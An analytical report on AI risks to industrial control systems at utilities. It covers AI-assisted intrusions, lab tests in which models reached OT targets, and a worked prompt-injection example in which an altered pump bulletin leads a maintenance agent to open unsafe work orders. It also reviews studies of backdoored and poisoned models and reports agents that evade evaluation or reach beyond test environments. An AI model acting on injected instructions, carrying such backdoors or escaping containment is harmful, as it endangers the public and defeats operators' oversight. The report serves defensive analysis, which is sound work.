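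Within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network, Claude identified the server as a gateway towards OT and ranked it as an important target, although nobody had given it any information about industrial systems or asked it to look for them. Claude then studied the vendor's documentation and made many automated attempts to log in, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment.

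This is only partly a success for segmentation. Anyone on the office network could apparently reach the gateway's login page, and the single password it required was mostly what stopped the attacker. If the utility had kept the manufacturer's default password, the attacker could have got in. But Dragos overstates the route by calling it a "viable access pathway", since the attacker never got past the login page.

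More worryingly, Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had set out to reach OT or knew much about it. Without the model, this person might have copied the customer database and left, never realising what the gateway was. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing centre, similarly warns that AI widens the pool of people who can go after OT, although it has not yet brought them new techniques. If that is right, a utility can no longer treat an ordinary data theft as a problem only for its office network.

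Most of the evidence consists of the attacker's own scripts, which show what the attacker tried more completely than what happened inside the utility. Dragos says that people working by hand would have taken considerably longer to map the network, and that AI cut the development of tools from days or weeks to hours. Its investigators are experienced, but they had no similar intrusion without AI for comparison. Their judgements are plausible, especially since the main program Claude wrote ran to 17,000 lines, but one case can't show how much time AI usually saves.

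### Inside Booz Allen's model factory

The Monterrey attacker did not get far enough to show what a model would do beyond the gateway. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting and technology company, tested this in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, and published the results on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* describes a testbed modelled on a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of IT and OT devices arranged in the layered zones that a working factory uses. The devices included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

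The models achieved all eight objectives the company set. One model took just over 16 minutes to get through the perimeter and start acting in the control zone. In another test, an agent found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it within minutes. The operators had told the models where the subnetworks began and ended, but supplied no source code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study, adds that the operators gave general directions.

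The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting any vulnerability and before any action with a physical effect. The approvals kept the laboratory safe, but they make the timing harder to interpret. An approver who rejects a bad idea gives the model help that a real attacker with little expertise could not. But if the clock kept running while the models waited for approval, they could have looked slower than they were. The 16 minutes were also counted from the perimeter, so they exclude any time a real attacker would spend getting there.

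The SCADA test is the most informative about segmentation. A model first changed the wrong version of the operators' interface, which had no effect on their screens. It then worked out which version the control room was using and put its own display there. It also found that a single SCADA gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 OT devices across two process areas, including every controller the model had identified.

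A SCADA system has to reach the controllers, and a firewall that allows traffic between adjacent Purdue levels will let those connections through. Two process areas could therefore look well separated on a plant diagram even though one compromised server would give access to both. To find out how much protection segmentation provides, an engineer has to trace which machines can send commands to which others, including over permitted routes. An AI model can now do the same tracing quickly for an attacker.

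The model wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. It did take over a display, but *The Factory Is Still Running* (Eurasia Review, 2026), an opinion article on the test, rightly notes that the model only inferred the ability this phrase describes. Nobody showed that false readings deceived a real operator. A full-screen takeover is also much easier to notice than Stuxnet's deception was.

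Earlier AI models could also change approach after a failed attempt, but newer ones do it better. In an Anthropic simulation from summer 2025, a tool given to Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes failed, and in one case the model switched to another known technique with the same purpose. This matters for segmentation because a blocked connection used to delay intruders, who often had to call somebody with a different speciality. Each barrier causes less delay when an agent can try the next route immediately.

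By the calculation in the previous section, eight successes out of eight would support only a success rate above about 69%, at 95% confidence, even if the objectives were independent trials drawn at random. They were not a random sample, because Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the network. The company used two models and declined to name them, which makes the test hard to repeat. It calls the results preliminary and says the effects at a real site would depend on the equipment, the engineering safeguards and the access an attacker had.

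### Plans, controllers and office networks

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, ran a much larger but narrower study of whether models can plan an attack on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests of ten models. Of these, 13,884 were individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 were simulated runs. The 90% in the headline therefore describes a minority of the tests.

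| Models in the Frenos study | Success rate for attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Strongest non-US open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos gave the models the information they worked from and used simulated environments. It says the study did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. It also reports that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. The second error is serious for network separation, because a plan that assumes access to the controller skips the problem of getting past segmentation. The results are better evidence that leading models can supply process knowledge than that they can cross a guarded boundary.

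The vendor of a commercial model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. If commercial models are better at planning than open-weight ones, vendors still have a chance to stop attackers who use the best models. This protection is incomplete, since the Monterrey attacker relied on commercial services anyway.

An experiment with real controllers produced less impressive results. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of WAGO controller to another. The process took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and ended by permanently disabling the device. That is a failure for an attacker who wants quiet control of a pump, but it may be good enough for one who wants the pump to stop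 working. The cost is small for most people who would attempt such an attack, though an attacker who needs a spare controller to practise on has to find one.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) had earlier tested models on the office side of the boundary. Each of 18 US and Chinese models controlled an attacking computer on a live, defended business network, and the company scored them from the network's own records rather than the models' claims. All but one broke in. Four gained full administrative control, and four more got as far as moving between machines. But Booz Allen judged only Anthropic's Claude Mythos able to complete a full intrusion. With an employee's stolen login, it gained administrator control in every attempt, and it was the only model that also succeeded from outside without one.

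Those figures describe the field in summer 2026, and Booz Allen has since tested newer models and revised the rankings. The figures may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because each model worked without supporting software. Claude Sonnet originally ranked near the bottom, but it rivalled Claude Mythos when the testers added a program that connected it to tools and memory.

Model refusals also proved to be an unreliable barrier. In the same study, OpenAI's general model refused one of the tasks, but a version tuned for cybersecurity accepted it. Booz Allen concludes that testers can't assume a refusal in one setting will hold in another.

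None of this evidence directly shows whether a model can get from the office network to the plant, but it does suggest that operators should plan for attackers who control the entire office network, including its accounts. Many sites have a firewall in front of the plant but let staff use the same login on both sides. At these sites, an attacker with administrator control of the office network could cross into the plant using a legitimate user's login, as the attackers in Ukraine did.

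### Dragos and Booz Allen on what is new

In May, Dragos wrote that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems). It also said it had not observed attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and it criticized some public discussion for amplifying fear and hype. Five months later, Booz Allen reported that models had completed every industrial objective it set. The two companies' statements conflict less than they appear to.

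Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Help Net Security observes that a skilled engineer could have taken the same steps, but the models combined work that had taken several specialists days into a single run. Dragos also found familiar techniques at Monterrey, which AI had turned into working tools unusually fast. Respondents to the SANS survey also named largely the same entry points as a year earlier. Booz Allen and Dragos therefore think that AI lets attackers exploit old weaknesses faster and with less expertise.

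Segmentation protected networks because few people knew the existing attack techniques and had the patience to combine them. If a model gives those techniques to many more people, segmentation becomes weaker without anyone inventing a new one. A water utility can therefore be less safe than it was two years ago even if Dragos is entirely right that the capabilities are not new.

There is still disagreement over how far the laboratory results apply to working plants. Dragos bases its judgement on actual intrusions, where attackers meet unfamiliar equipment and staff who may notice them. But that judgement predates the Booz Allen test, and the Monterrey intrusion in January used the models available then. The Booz Allen test shows what newer models can do under favourable conditions, on a network the company's own staff built and with people on hand to approve each step. The laboratory was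 realistic in some respects, because default passwords and unprotected control messages are common in real plants too. The published accounts describe altered screens and a controlled arm movement, but none describes a model causing planned physical damage or defeating an independent safety system.

Both companies have a financial interest in the conclusion. Dragos sells OT monitoring and recommends it as the answer to Monterrey. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security monitoring and testbeds for industrial systems, and the company promotes its own defensive product, Vellox Labs Guile, alongside its index of AI attackers. In Booz Allen's magazine, Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* that security must go beyond compliance to defeat threats already inside OT systems. That may be good advice, but Booz Allen could earn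 money from clients who follow it.

Dragos sells monitoring, and a more frightening claim would probably have sold more of it, so its denial of novel capability is a little more credible. Booz Allen's most dramatic result warrants more caution until someone independent repeats it. Frenos and Forescout also sell security products, though Forescout at least published an experiment that went wrong.

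### Which barriers still work

The failures recorded at Monterrey and in Chantilly are more useful to an operator than the overall scores, because they show which kinds of barrier hindered the models.

| Barrier | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Password on the industrial gateway | Monterrey utility | Every login attempt failed |
| Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint protection | Booz Allen testbed | Slowed or blocked some actions, but the models often found another route |
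| Controller's rejection of a stop command | Booz Allen testbed | Blocked the command at first |
| Local-control setting on a motor | Booz Allen testbed | Prevented a remote start in one run |

A machine in local control, such as a motor, ignores remote commands regardless of who sends them or how much the sender knows. If staff can change the setting only by hand at the machine, an attacker elsewhere can't get around it by trying more passwords or reading more manuals. A one-way gateway has the same advantage because it has no return path for commands, so an attacker can't find one by searching faster.

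A guarded two-way connection is different, because its safety depends on the attacker failing to find a valid login, a flaw or a trusted machine on the other side. With AI, that search takes less effort. A strong password still helps a great deal, since a model can't guess a long random one any better than ordinary software can. But a defence that relies on taking a long time to find or understand gives less protection than it used to, and faster discovery of software flaws weakens it further. Attackers inside the plant are also harder for endpoint protection and network monitoring to detect. InfoCom reports that Booz Allen's agents became less visible when they used the equipment's own protocols and connections it already trusted.

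Physical separation has its own gaps. In the SANS survey, 24% of respondents named removable media as an entry point, up from 15% a year before. Such media include the USB drives and engineering laptops that carry updates into plants with no outside connection. The share naming supply-chain compromise rose from 21% to 30%. Neither route requires AI. In recent months, attackers have disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, and no one has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

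The safest design for the pumping station would be a one-way gateway that sends readings out and accepts no commands from outside. But the utility would then have to send someone to the site to change a set point, and with dozens of stations it probably can't afford to. So it keeps a two-way connection to the control centre. That connection is reasonably safe if only a few machines can use it and none of them shares logins with the office. Every additional system that can send commands through it, including any AI agent the utility installs, gives an intruder another way in.

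## What happens when the AI has tools and access inside the network?

A utility that guards the connection to its pumps may still buy software that has permission to use its systems. A maintenance assistant needs to read maintenance records to be useful, so operators have to give it access. Firewalls and passwords keep out people who lack permission, but an AI agent usually has it.

### Where operators use AI today

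CISA and its partner agencies give examples of AI use at each level of the Purdue model.

| Purdue level | At the water utility | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tank sensor, pump motor | Supplies readings for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controller | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble |
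| 3 | Historian and other site-wide systems | Predictive models forecast maintenance, and AI recommends actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business network | Language models and agents support business processes, and other tools analyse plant and office data together |

The agencies mix established uses with potential ones and give no counts, so we can't tell from their list how common these uses are. But the split between predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5 matters for security. A predictive model for a pump bearing might take a dozen vibration readings and return a probability of failure. An attacker who falsifies the readings can make the prediction wrong, but can't instruct the model to do anything else, because it accepts no text and has no tools. A language model accepts any text, and an agent built on one can act on what it reads.

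Analysing exported data can still put the plant at risk, even though the data only travels outwards. The analysis is usually meant to change something at the plant, so the result has to get back in, and a person often carries it across the boundary.

### How a bulletin becomes a work order

Suppose the water utility installs a maintenance assistant on its business network. The assistant can fetch bulletins from the pump manufacturer's website, look up exported pump data and open work orders. It has no connection to any controller. It then fetches a bulletin that an attacker has altered. The bulletin now contains an instruction, which a human reader would probably miss, for any AI system to open a work order for every pump of that type to raise its high-pressure trip point from 8.5 bar to 11, which is 1 bar more than the water main can withstand.

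| Step | Ordinary control | What it checks | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant fetches the bulletin | Web filter and malware scanner | Whether the site is approved and the file carries malicious code | The manufacturer's own site and a file of plain text |
| The model reads the bulletin | Endpoint protection | Whether a suspicious program starts | No new program |
| The assistant logs in to the maintenance system | Account permissions | Whether this account may open work orders | A valid account with that permission |
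| The assistant opens the orders | Form checks | Whether the pump numbers exist and the fields are complete | Correct, complete forms |
| A planner approves the orders | Human review | Whether the work looks routine | Orders that cite a real bulletin |
| A technician changes the settings | Change control | Whether the technician has an approved order | An approved order |
| The new settings take effect | Plant network monitoring | Whether unusual commands cross the network | None, because the technician used the panel at the station |

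Only the person who altered the bulletin broke a rule in this example. The assistant read untrusted text, used valid credentials and sent a request it was allowed to send. The audit log accurately records who opened, approved and completed each order, but an investigator will find no trace of the attacker in it.

Some of the strongest barriers in the previous section don't help here. A one-way gateway doesn't stop this command, because the technician carries it from the office by van. Putting the motor in local control only blocks remote commands, and the technician is standing next to the motor. The independent pressure monitor doesn't help either, because it now has the wrong limit.

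The attacker would need to know roughly where the trip point was and how much the main could take. An attacker who knew less could try something cruder, such as scheduling every pump for service on the same day, but a planner would be more likely to notice.

The planner could also stop the trip-point change by phoning the manufacturer, and so could a technician who knew the pipe's rating. They would be checking whether the change was right, while the controls in the table mostly check whether someone was allowed to make it. CISA and its partners suggest that operators put recommendations from passive AI systems through their existing change management. The utility in the example does this, but the process fails because the reviewer checks the form of the order and not the reason for it. If a rule had required an engineer to recalculate any new trip point, the engineer would have caught the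 error without anyone having to suspect the AI.

If the utility let the assistant write set points directly, the planner and the technician would no longer be part of the process and would lose their chance to notice a problem. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators are aware of them.

### Prompt injection

The altered bulletin is an example of prompt injection. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes a simpler case in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI to approve them for interview.

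Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and badly written software runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so nothing a user types can become a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. The utility's instructions, the engineer's question and the manufacturer's bulletin all reach it as one sequence of tokens.

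Developers try to prevent prompt injection by detecting injected instructions, marking outside text as data, or training models to prioritize their real instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that all these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC thinks a complete fix may never arrive, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

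The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. The person who altered the bulletin can't open work orders at the utility, but the assistant can. Conventional software can often prevent this by checking on whose behalf it is acting. A model that has read the bulletin and the engineer's question together can't reliably tell whose request it is carrying out. The NCSC therefore advises designers to limit the damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre as saying that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

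A public competition gives some idea of the remaining risk. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants to manipulate 13 leading models without the user noticing. The models worked as agents in 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code or operating a computer. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

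The 17-fold difference suggests that developers can do a lot to make models more resistant. But a 0.5% success rate isn't low enough for a system that attackers can target repeatedly. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 139 of them for a slightly better than even chance of success against the most resistant model, and eight against the least resistant. Real attempts don't meet those conditions, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a commercial service before they send anything to the utility.

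Both of those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Gray Swan reran the competition several times up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI developer Reflection. The scenarios include irreversible harms such as deleted data and unintended payments. The report mentions no industrial scenario, so the results are evidence about agents that read documents and use tools, as the maintenance assistant does, but not about plants. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject, though it also shares attack data with the developers and with government institutes in the UK and the US.

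### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Yet its first sentence states that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies give no figures, but if they are right, some operators are already using agents in ways the guidance advises against.

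"Low-risk" is also difficult to apply. The agencies sensibly recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but the classification depends on how far the utility follows the consequences. Opening a work order looks clerical, and anyone can cancel the order a minute later. But if a technician has already carried out the order to change the trip point and the main has burst, cancelling the order won't undo the damage.

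The agencies illustrate the risks with invented cases. In one, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted account. In another case, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs, even though the insider does not.

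An agent can cause trouble without an attacker. The guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. At a water utility, an agent told to reduce the number of alarms might recommend wider alarm limits.

Investigators may also struggle to work out what happened afterwards. Agents produce long, repetitive logs, their tools may act outside the monitored part of the system, and the same prompt can lead to different actions. CISA and its partners advise operators to log AI activity under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. This would at least let the utility find every order the assistant had opened since it fetched the bulletin.

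The Five Eyes guidance warns that agents may behave differently during evaluation and may bypass their instructions to reach a goal. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached outside organisations' real systems. Operators should therefore not assume that a test environment or a network boundary will contain a capable agent. However, those agents were working on hacking exercises, so the incidents don't show that a maintenance assistant would attack a plant.

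The guidance is based on expert judgement, without test results or real incidents, and deals mainly with IT environments. It refers operators of industrial equipment to the nine-agency document from December 2025. Both documents apply to an assistant that runs in the office but causes changes at the pumps, so the utility has to make sure that its IT and plant engineers don't each assume the other is responsible for it.

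### Shadow AI at 27 Australian operators

Any rule about agents covers only the AI that an organisation knows about. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) studied the AI that organisations don't know about in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. The researchers are from CSIRO, and some of them also worked on the review of AI and infrastructure. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organisations, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Ten of the organisations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. They ranged from fewer than 100 employees to more than 5,000.

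All but one of the organisations reported that staff used AI tools without approval, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. One interviewee put usage at 80% or 90% of staff. People mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, research regulations and get help with code. Interviewees mentioned ChatGPT most often. Users included administrators with wide access to company systems.

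Staff used unapproved tools mostly because they wanted to save time, the tools were cheap or free, and approved alternatives arrived late or did less. One interviewee described databases from the 1980s, and others said that regulatory and planning cycles of four or five years left little room to buy new technology. Shadow use often continued after the organisation provided an approved tool, most commonly Microsoft Copilot.

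Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify three mechanisms by which this use weakens security:

- **Boundary bypass.** Staff send company data to outside services that the organisation's controls don't cover. Examples included engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions. One organisation's monitoring recorded more than 1,300 data-loss alerts in a month.
- **Unassessed capability expansion.** An approved product gains AI features that nobody has reviewed, or staff use it in ways that nobody assessed. In one organisation, AI analysis could reveal what a colleague earned without breaking any access rule.
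- **Loss of observability.** Technically skilled staff install or build tools outside the approval process. Some had set up systems that search internal documents with a language model, and managers learned of them only when the builders wanted to share them.

Several interviewees considered the leaks minor because they contained no customer data, but that may be the wrong test for a utility. CISA and its partners say that network diagrams, asset inventories and schematics have lasting value to attackers. An attacker would get an uploaded drawing only if the AI company leaked it or someone broke into the employee's account. But the utility can't recall the drawing or quickly change its pipes to make the drawing out of date.

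The salary example shows another way to get around a security boundary without breaking the access rules. Those rules usually set which files a person may open, on the assumption that nobody will read them all and combine what they find. An employee with an AI assistant can do that in a minute. An intruder who takes over the employee's account can use the same assistant to look for whatever the files reveal about the plant.

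The study found no unapproved agents, no shadow AI in safety-critical functions and no major incident. Interviewees were quite firm that staff only chatted with the tools, so someone still had to copy the answer into a report or program. That step leaves a chance to catch mistakes, though interviewees doubted that everyone checked. The finding does not cover agents that operators had approved.

The interviewees were senior people describing their own organisations, and many admitted that they couldn't see everything. Only one of the 32 held a security and risk role. If staff can build a document search system without their managers' knowledge, the managers' confidence that nobody has built an agent is less reliable. It's also uncertain that there were no major incidents, because poor records make it harder to trace a bad decision to an AI answer. The interviewees came from professional networks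 in one country and aren't presented as a statistically representative sample. The interviews are still good evidence that shadow AI is common even in tightly regulated organisations, since managers have little reason to exaggerate their lack of control.

Few of the organisations thought banning the tools would solve the problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, was the only one they all blocked, on government advice. Interviewees pointed out that an employee can photograph a screen with a phone, and that a ban may move the activity to personal devices, where the employer can't see it. Most preferred a mix of monitoring, training and approved substitutes. A substitute gives the employer logs and a contract, but may also bring unwanted features. At least one organisation had switched off agent functions in its tools.

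### AI that comes with the equipment

An operator can also acquire AI without choosing it, because suppliers build it into their products. Some of the Australian interviewees complained that vendors turned on AI features themselves, changed the underlying model whenever they liked, or mentioned AI only in small print. They were talking about business software, but CISA and its partners describe a similar trend in industrial equipment. Their example from current devices is a model that predicts changes in a power grid's frequency. They expect later devices to use AI for engineering work and modifying control.

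The agencies note that built-in AI may need the internet to function. That connection is often a larger change than the predictive model, which may be harmless in itself. Suppose the utility replaces an old motor drive at the pumping station with one that predicts bearing failures. The drive sends vibration readings to the manufacturer's cloud service, which returns a forecast. The utility now has a link from a level 0 or level 1 device to an outside company, and the link bypasses all the levels the Purdue model puts between them.

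Firewalls commonly allow replies to any connection that a device inside the network has opened. A service that the utility thinks of as receiving data can therefore also send data to the drive, and the drive's software determines what happens to it. If the drive accepts only a forecast, the risk is fairly small. If it also accepts new settings or software, anyone who compromises the manufacturer's service may be able to change how the pump runs. The agencies warn that operators may be unable to tell which kind of drive they have bought, because a vendor may not disclose functions that make outside connections or alter engineering workflows. The companies behind the vendor's AI are even harder to identify.

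CISA and its partners advise operators to settle these matters in the contract. Operators should ask where the vendor hosts the model, whether the product can work on site or without a constant connection, and how to switch off the AI features. They should also require the vendor to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A large transmission company may be able to insist on all this, but a small water utility buying one drive probably has to accept the product as it is. The utility can still refuse the connection. With a one-way gateway, the readings would reach the manufacturer and the forecast could go to a planner in the office, but the utility would lose any feature that needs to send an answer back to the drive.

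## Can operators see what their AI systems depend on?

When the water utility buys a pump, its engineers can take it apart, and the manufacturer can usually tell them who made the bearings. An AI product is harder to inspect. Suppose the utility puts an assistant in its control centre to explain alarms and find the right procedure. The operator on shift sees only a text box, and the utility has a contract with a software vendor. The vendor may rent the language model from an AI company, which may rent its computers from a cloud provider.

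### Six layers behind one assistant

Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system, from the labelling of training data to the hardware. Six layers matter most for the control-centre assistant.

| Layer | What it is | What the utility can inspect if it rents the model | What it can inspect if it runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
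| Training data | Web pages, books and code from which the model learned | Almost nothing | Usually little, because many developers publish the weights without the data |
| Model weights | The billions of numbers that determine the model's answers | Nothing | The whole file |
| Retrieval documents | Manuals, procedures and fault reports that the assistant looks up | Its own documents | Its own documents |
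| Orchestration software | The program that finds documents, sends them to the model and runs its tools | Little, unless the vendor shares the code | The code, if it is open source or the utility's own |
| Cloud service | The computers that run the model | A contract and a status page | Its own servers, if it has them |
| Update channel | The route by which someone can replace any of the above | Release notes, if the vendor writes them | Each new version before installing it |

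The utility has the most control over the retrieval documents. The altered pump bulletin in the previous section was an attack on this layer. Once somebody noticed the change, staff could delete the bulletin and the assistant would stop using it.

The last column looks better than it is in practice. A utility that downloads an open-weight model has all of its parameters, but the utility's engineers still learn how the model behaves mostly by running it, as customers of a rented model do.

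### How a tampered model passes its tests

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a file name or a date, appears in its input. Thapa and colleagues point out that a backdoored model may pass standard validation if the test data never contain the trigger.

Random testing is as unlikely to find a trigger as any other rare bad input. If a trigger appears in one control-room message in a million, a test with 3,000 old messages has a 0.3% chance of including it.

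*SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that researchers altered to send login credentials to an outsider, but only when the system date was in 2026. The user saw the same reply either way. A utility that tested this agent in December 2025 could have asked it a million questions and found nothing. Testers could have caught the behavior by setting the clock forward, but only if they guessed that the date mattered.

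An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the weights of a finished model and distributing the altered copy, or by getting poisoned documents into the data a developer uses to train a new one. The second method could affect even a model that a utility rents from a reputable company.

### What the poisoning experiments found

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study covered 72 models trained from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An attack with 100 documents failed. For the 13-billion-parameter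 model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The backdoor in that experiment only made the model produce gibberish, which an operator would notice at once. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would persist through realistic post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and whether it would survive further training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that gave the attacker control of the machine.

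| Model size | Success with a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request | Success with a rare string that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models never issued the harmful command on a standard set of clean requests, and they scored about as well as clean models on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest models). An ordinary capability test would therefore not have revealed the poisoning.

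Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of requests on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the average success rate on a single try was at least about 8% and could be much higher. Their 0.1% dose is still roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the planted string worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective natural trigger at that dose. So the 250-document result applies to a nuisance attack, and a reliable takeover has so far required far more poisoned documents.

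A determined attacker may be able to get half a million documents into a model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. The most effective documents in the Hu experiment would also be hard to filter out because they looked like ordinary technical prose.

A vendor's later training can sometimes remove a backdoor from a poisoned model, but a utility can't count on it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers poisoned 90 examples, or 2% of the data that taught models to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Further training on clean human preference data disabled the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, with data from the same collection, but their backdoor barely changed. One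 possible reason is that the preference data taught models which requests to refuse, so it corrected the backdoor about refusals but had little effect on the one about computer commands.

All of these models are small by current standards. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in much larger models because success rose with size, but nobody in these studies tested that. None of the studies found a backdoor in a model that an infrastructure operator was using.

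The utility has one advantage over the vendor in finding natural triggers. If the trigger appears daily in the utility's control room, as a controller's name would, the utility's tests will include it even if the vendor's don't. At 8% or more per try, a few hundred such requests would almost certainly set off the harmful behaviour. Someone would still have to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

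### Scanning a model for backdoors

A utility with access to the weights could also try to scan them for backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner on 22 models. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". An engineer would have learned very little from a "suspicious" label, since 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean.

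Microsoft, where Tanveer works, has another scanner that did better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing them all. The backdoors in the 41 poisoned models also produced a fixed output, which is easier to recognise than a tendency to write insecure code.

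A third method examines only the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it to recover part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Both test models were very small, and an attacker who knew the method could hide the trigger from its main ranking.

These tools are useful to a company that distributes models. A water utility probably has nobody to run them, and if it rents its model, it has no weights to scan. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever triggers it. This works for an agent with tools, but not for a control-centre assistant that only gives advice.

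### When two safeguards fail together

The utility might add a second AI tool that reads the assistant's advice and flags anything unsafe. Suppose each tool fails on 1% of the occasions that matter. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 10,000 of those occasions (0.01 × 0.01).

Functional safety engineers don't usually accept that calculation, because two safeguards often have something in common, such as a power supply or a maintenance crew. In the beta-factor model, they let β (beta) stand for the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause which disables the other one too. If each fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is:

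β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With *p* at 1% and β at 10%, the probability of a double failure is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 11 in 10,000. Even this modest overlap makes a double failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards fail together, per 10,000 occasions | Three safeguards fail together, per 10,000 occasions |
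|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

A third safeguard hardly helps if it can fail for the same reason as the first two, so a utility that wants better protection should look for one that doesn't share that cause of failure.

Engineers estimate β for hardware from failure records and from checklists about separation and design. There is no comparable record for two tools that use the same language model. In normal use, β is probably well below 100%, because the tools get different instructions and even small changes in wording alter a model's answers. But both tools may miss the same error, as when GPT-5.5 wrote both a faulty controller program and the checks that approved it. If the model has a backdoor and the trigger appears in text that both tools read, β could be close to 100% for as long as the attack lasts.

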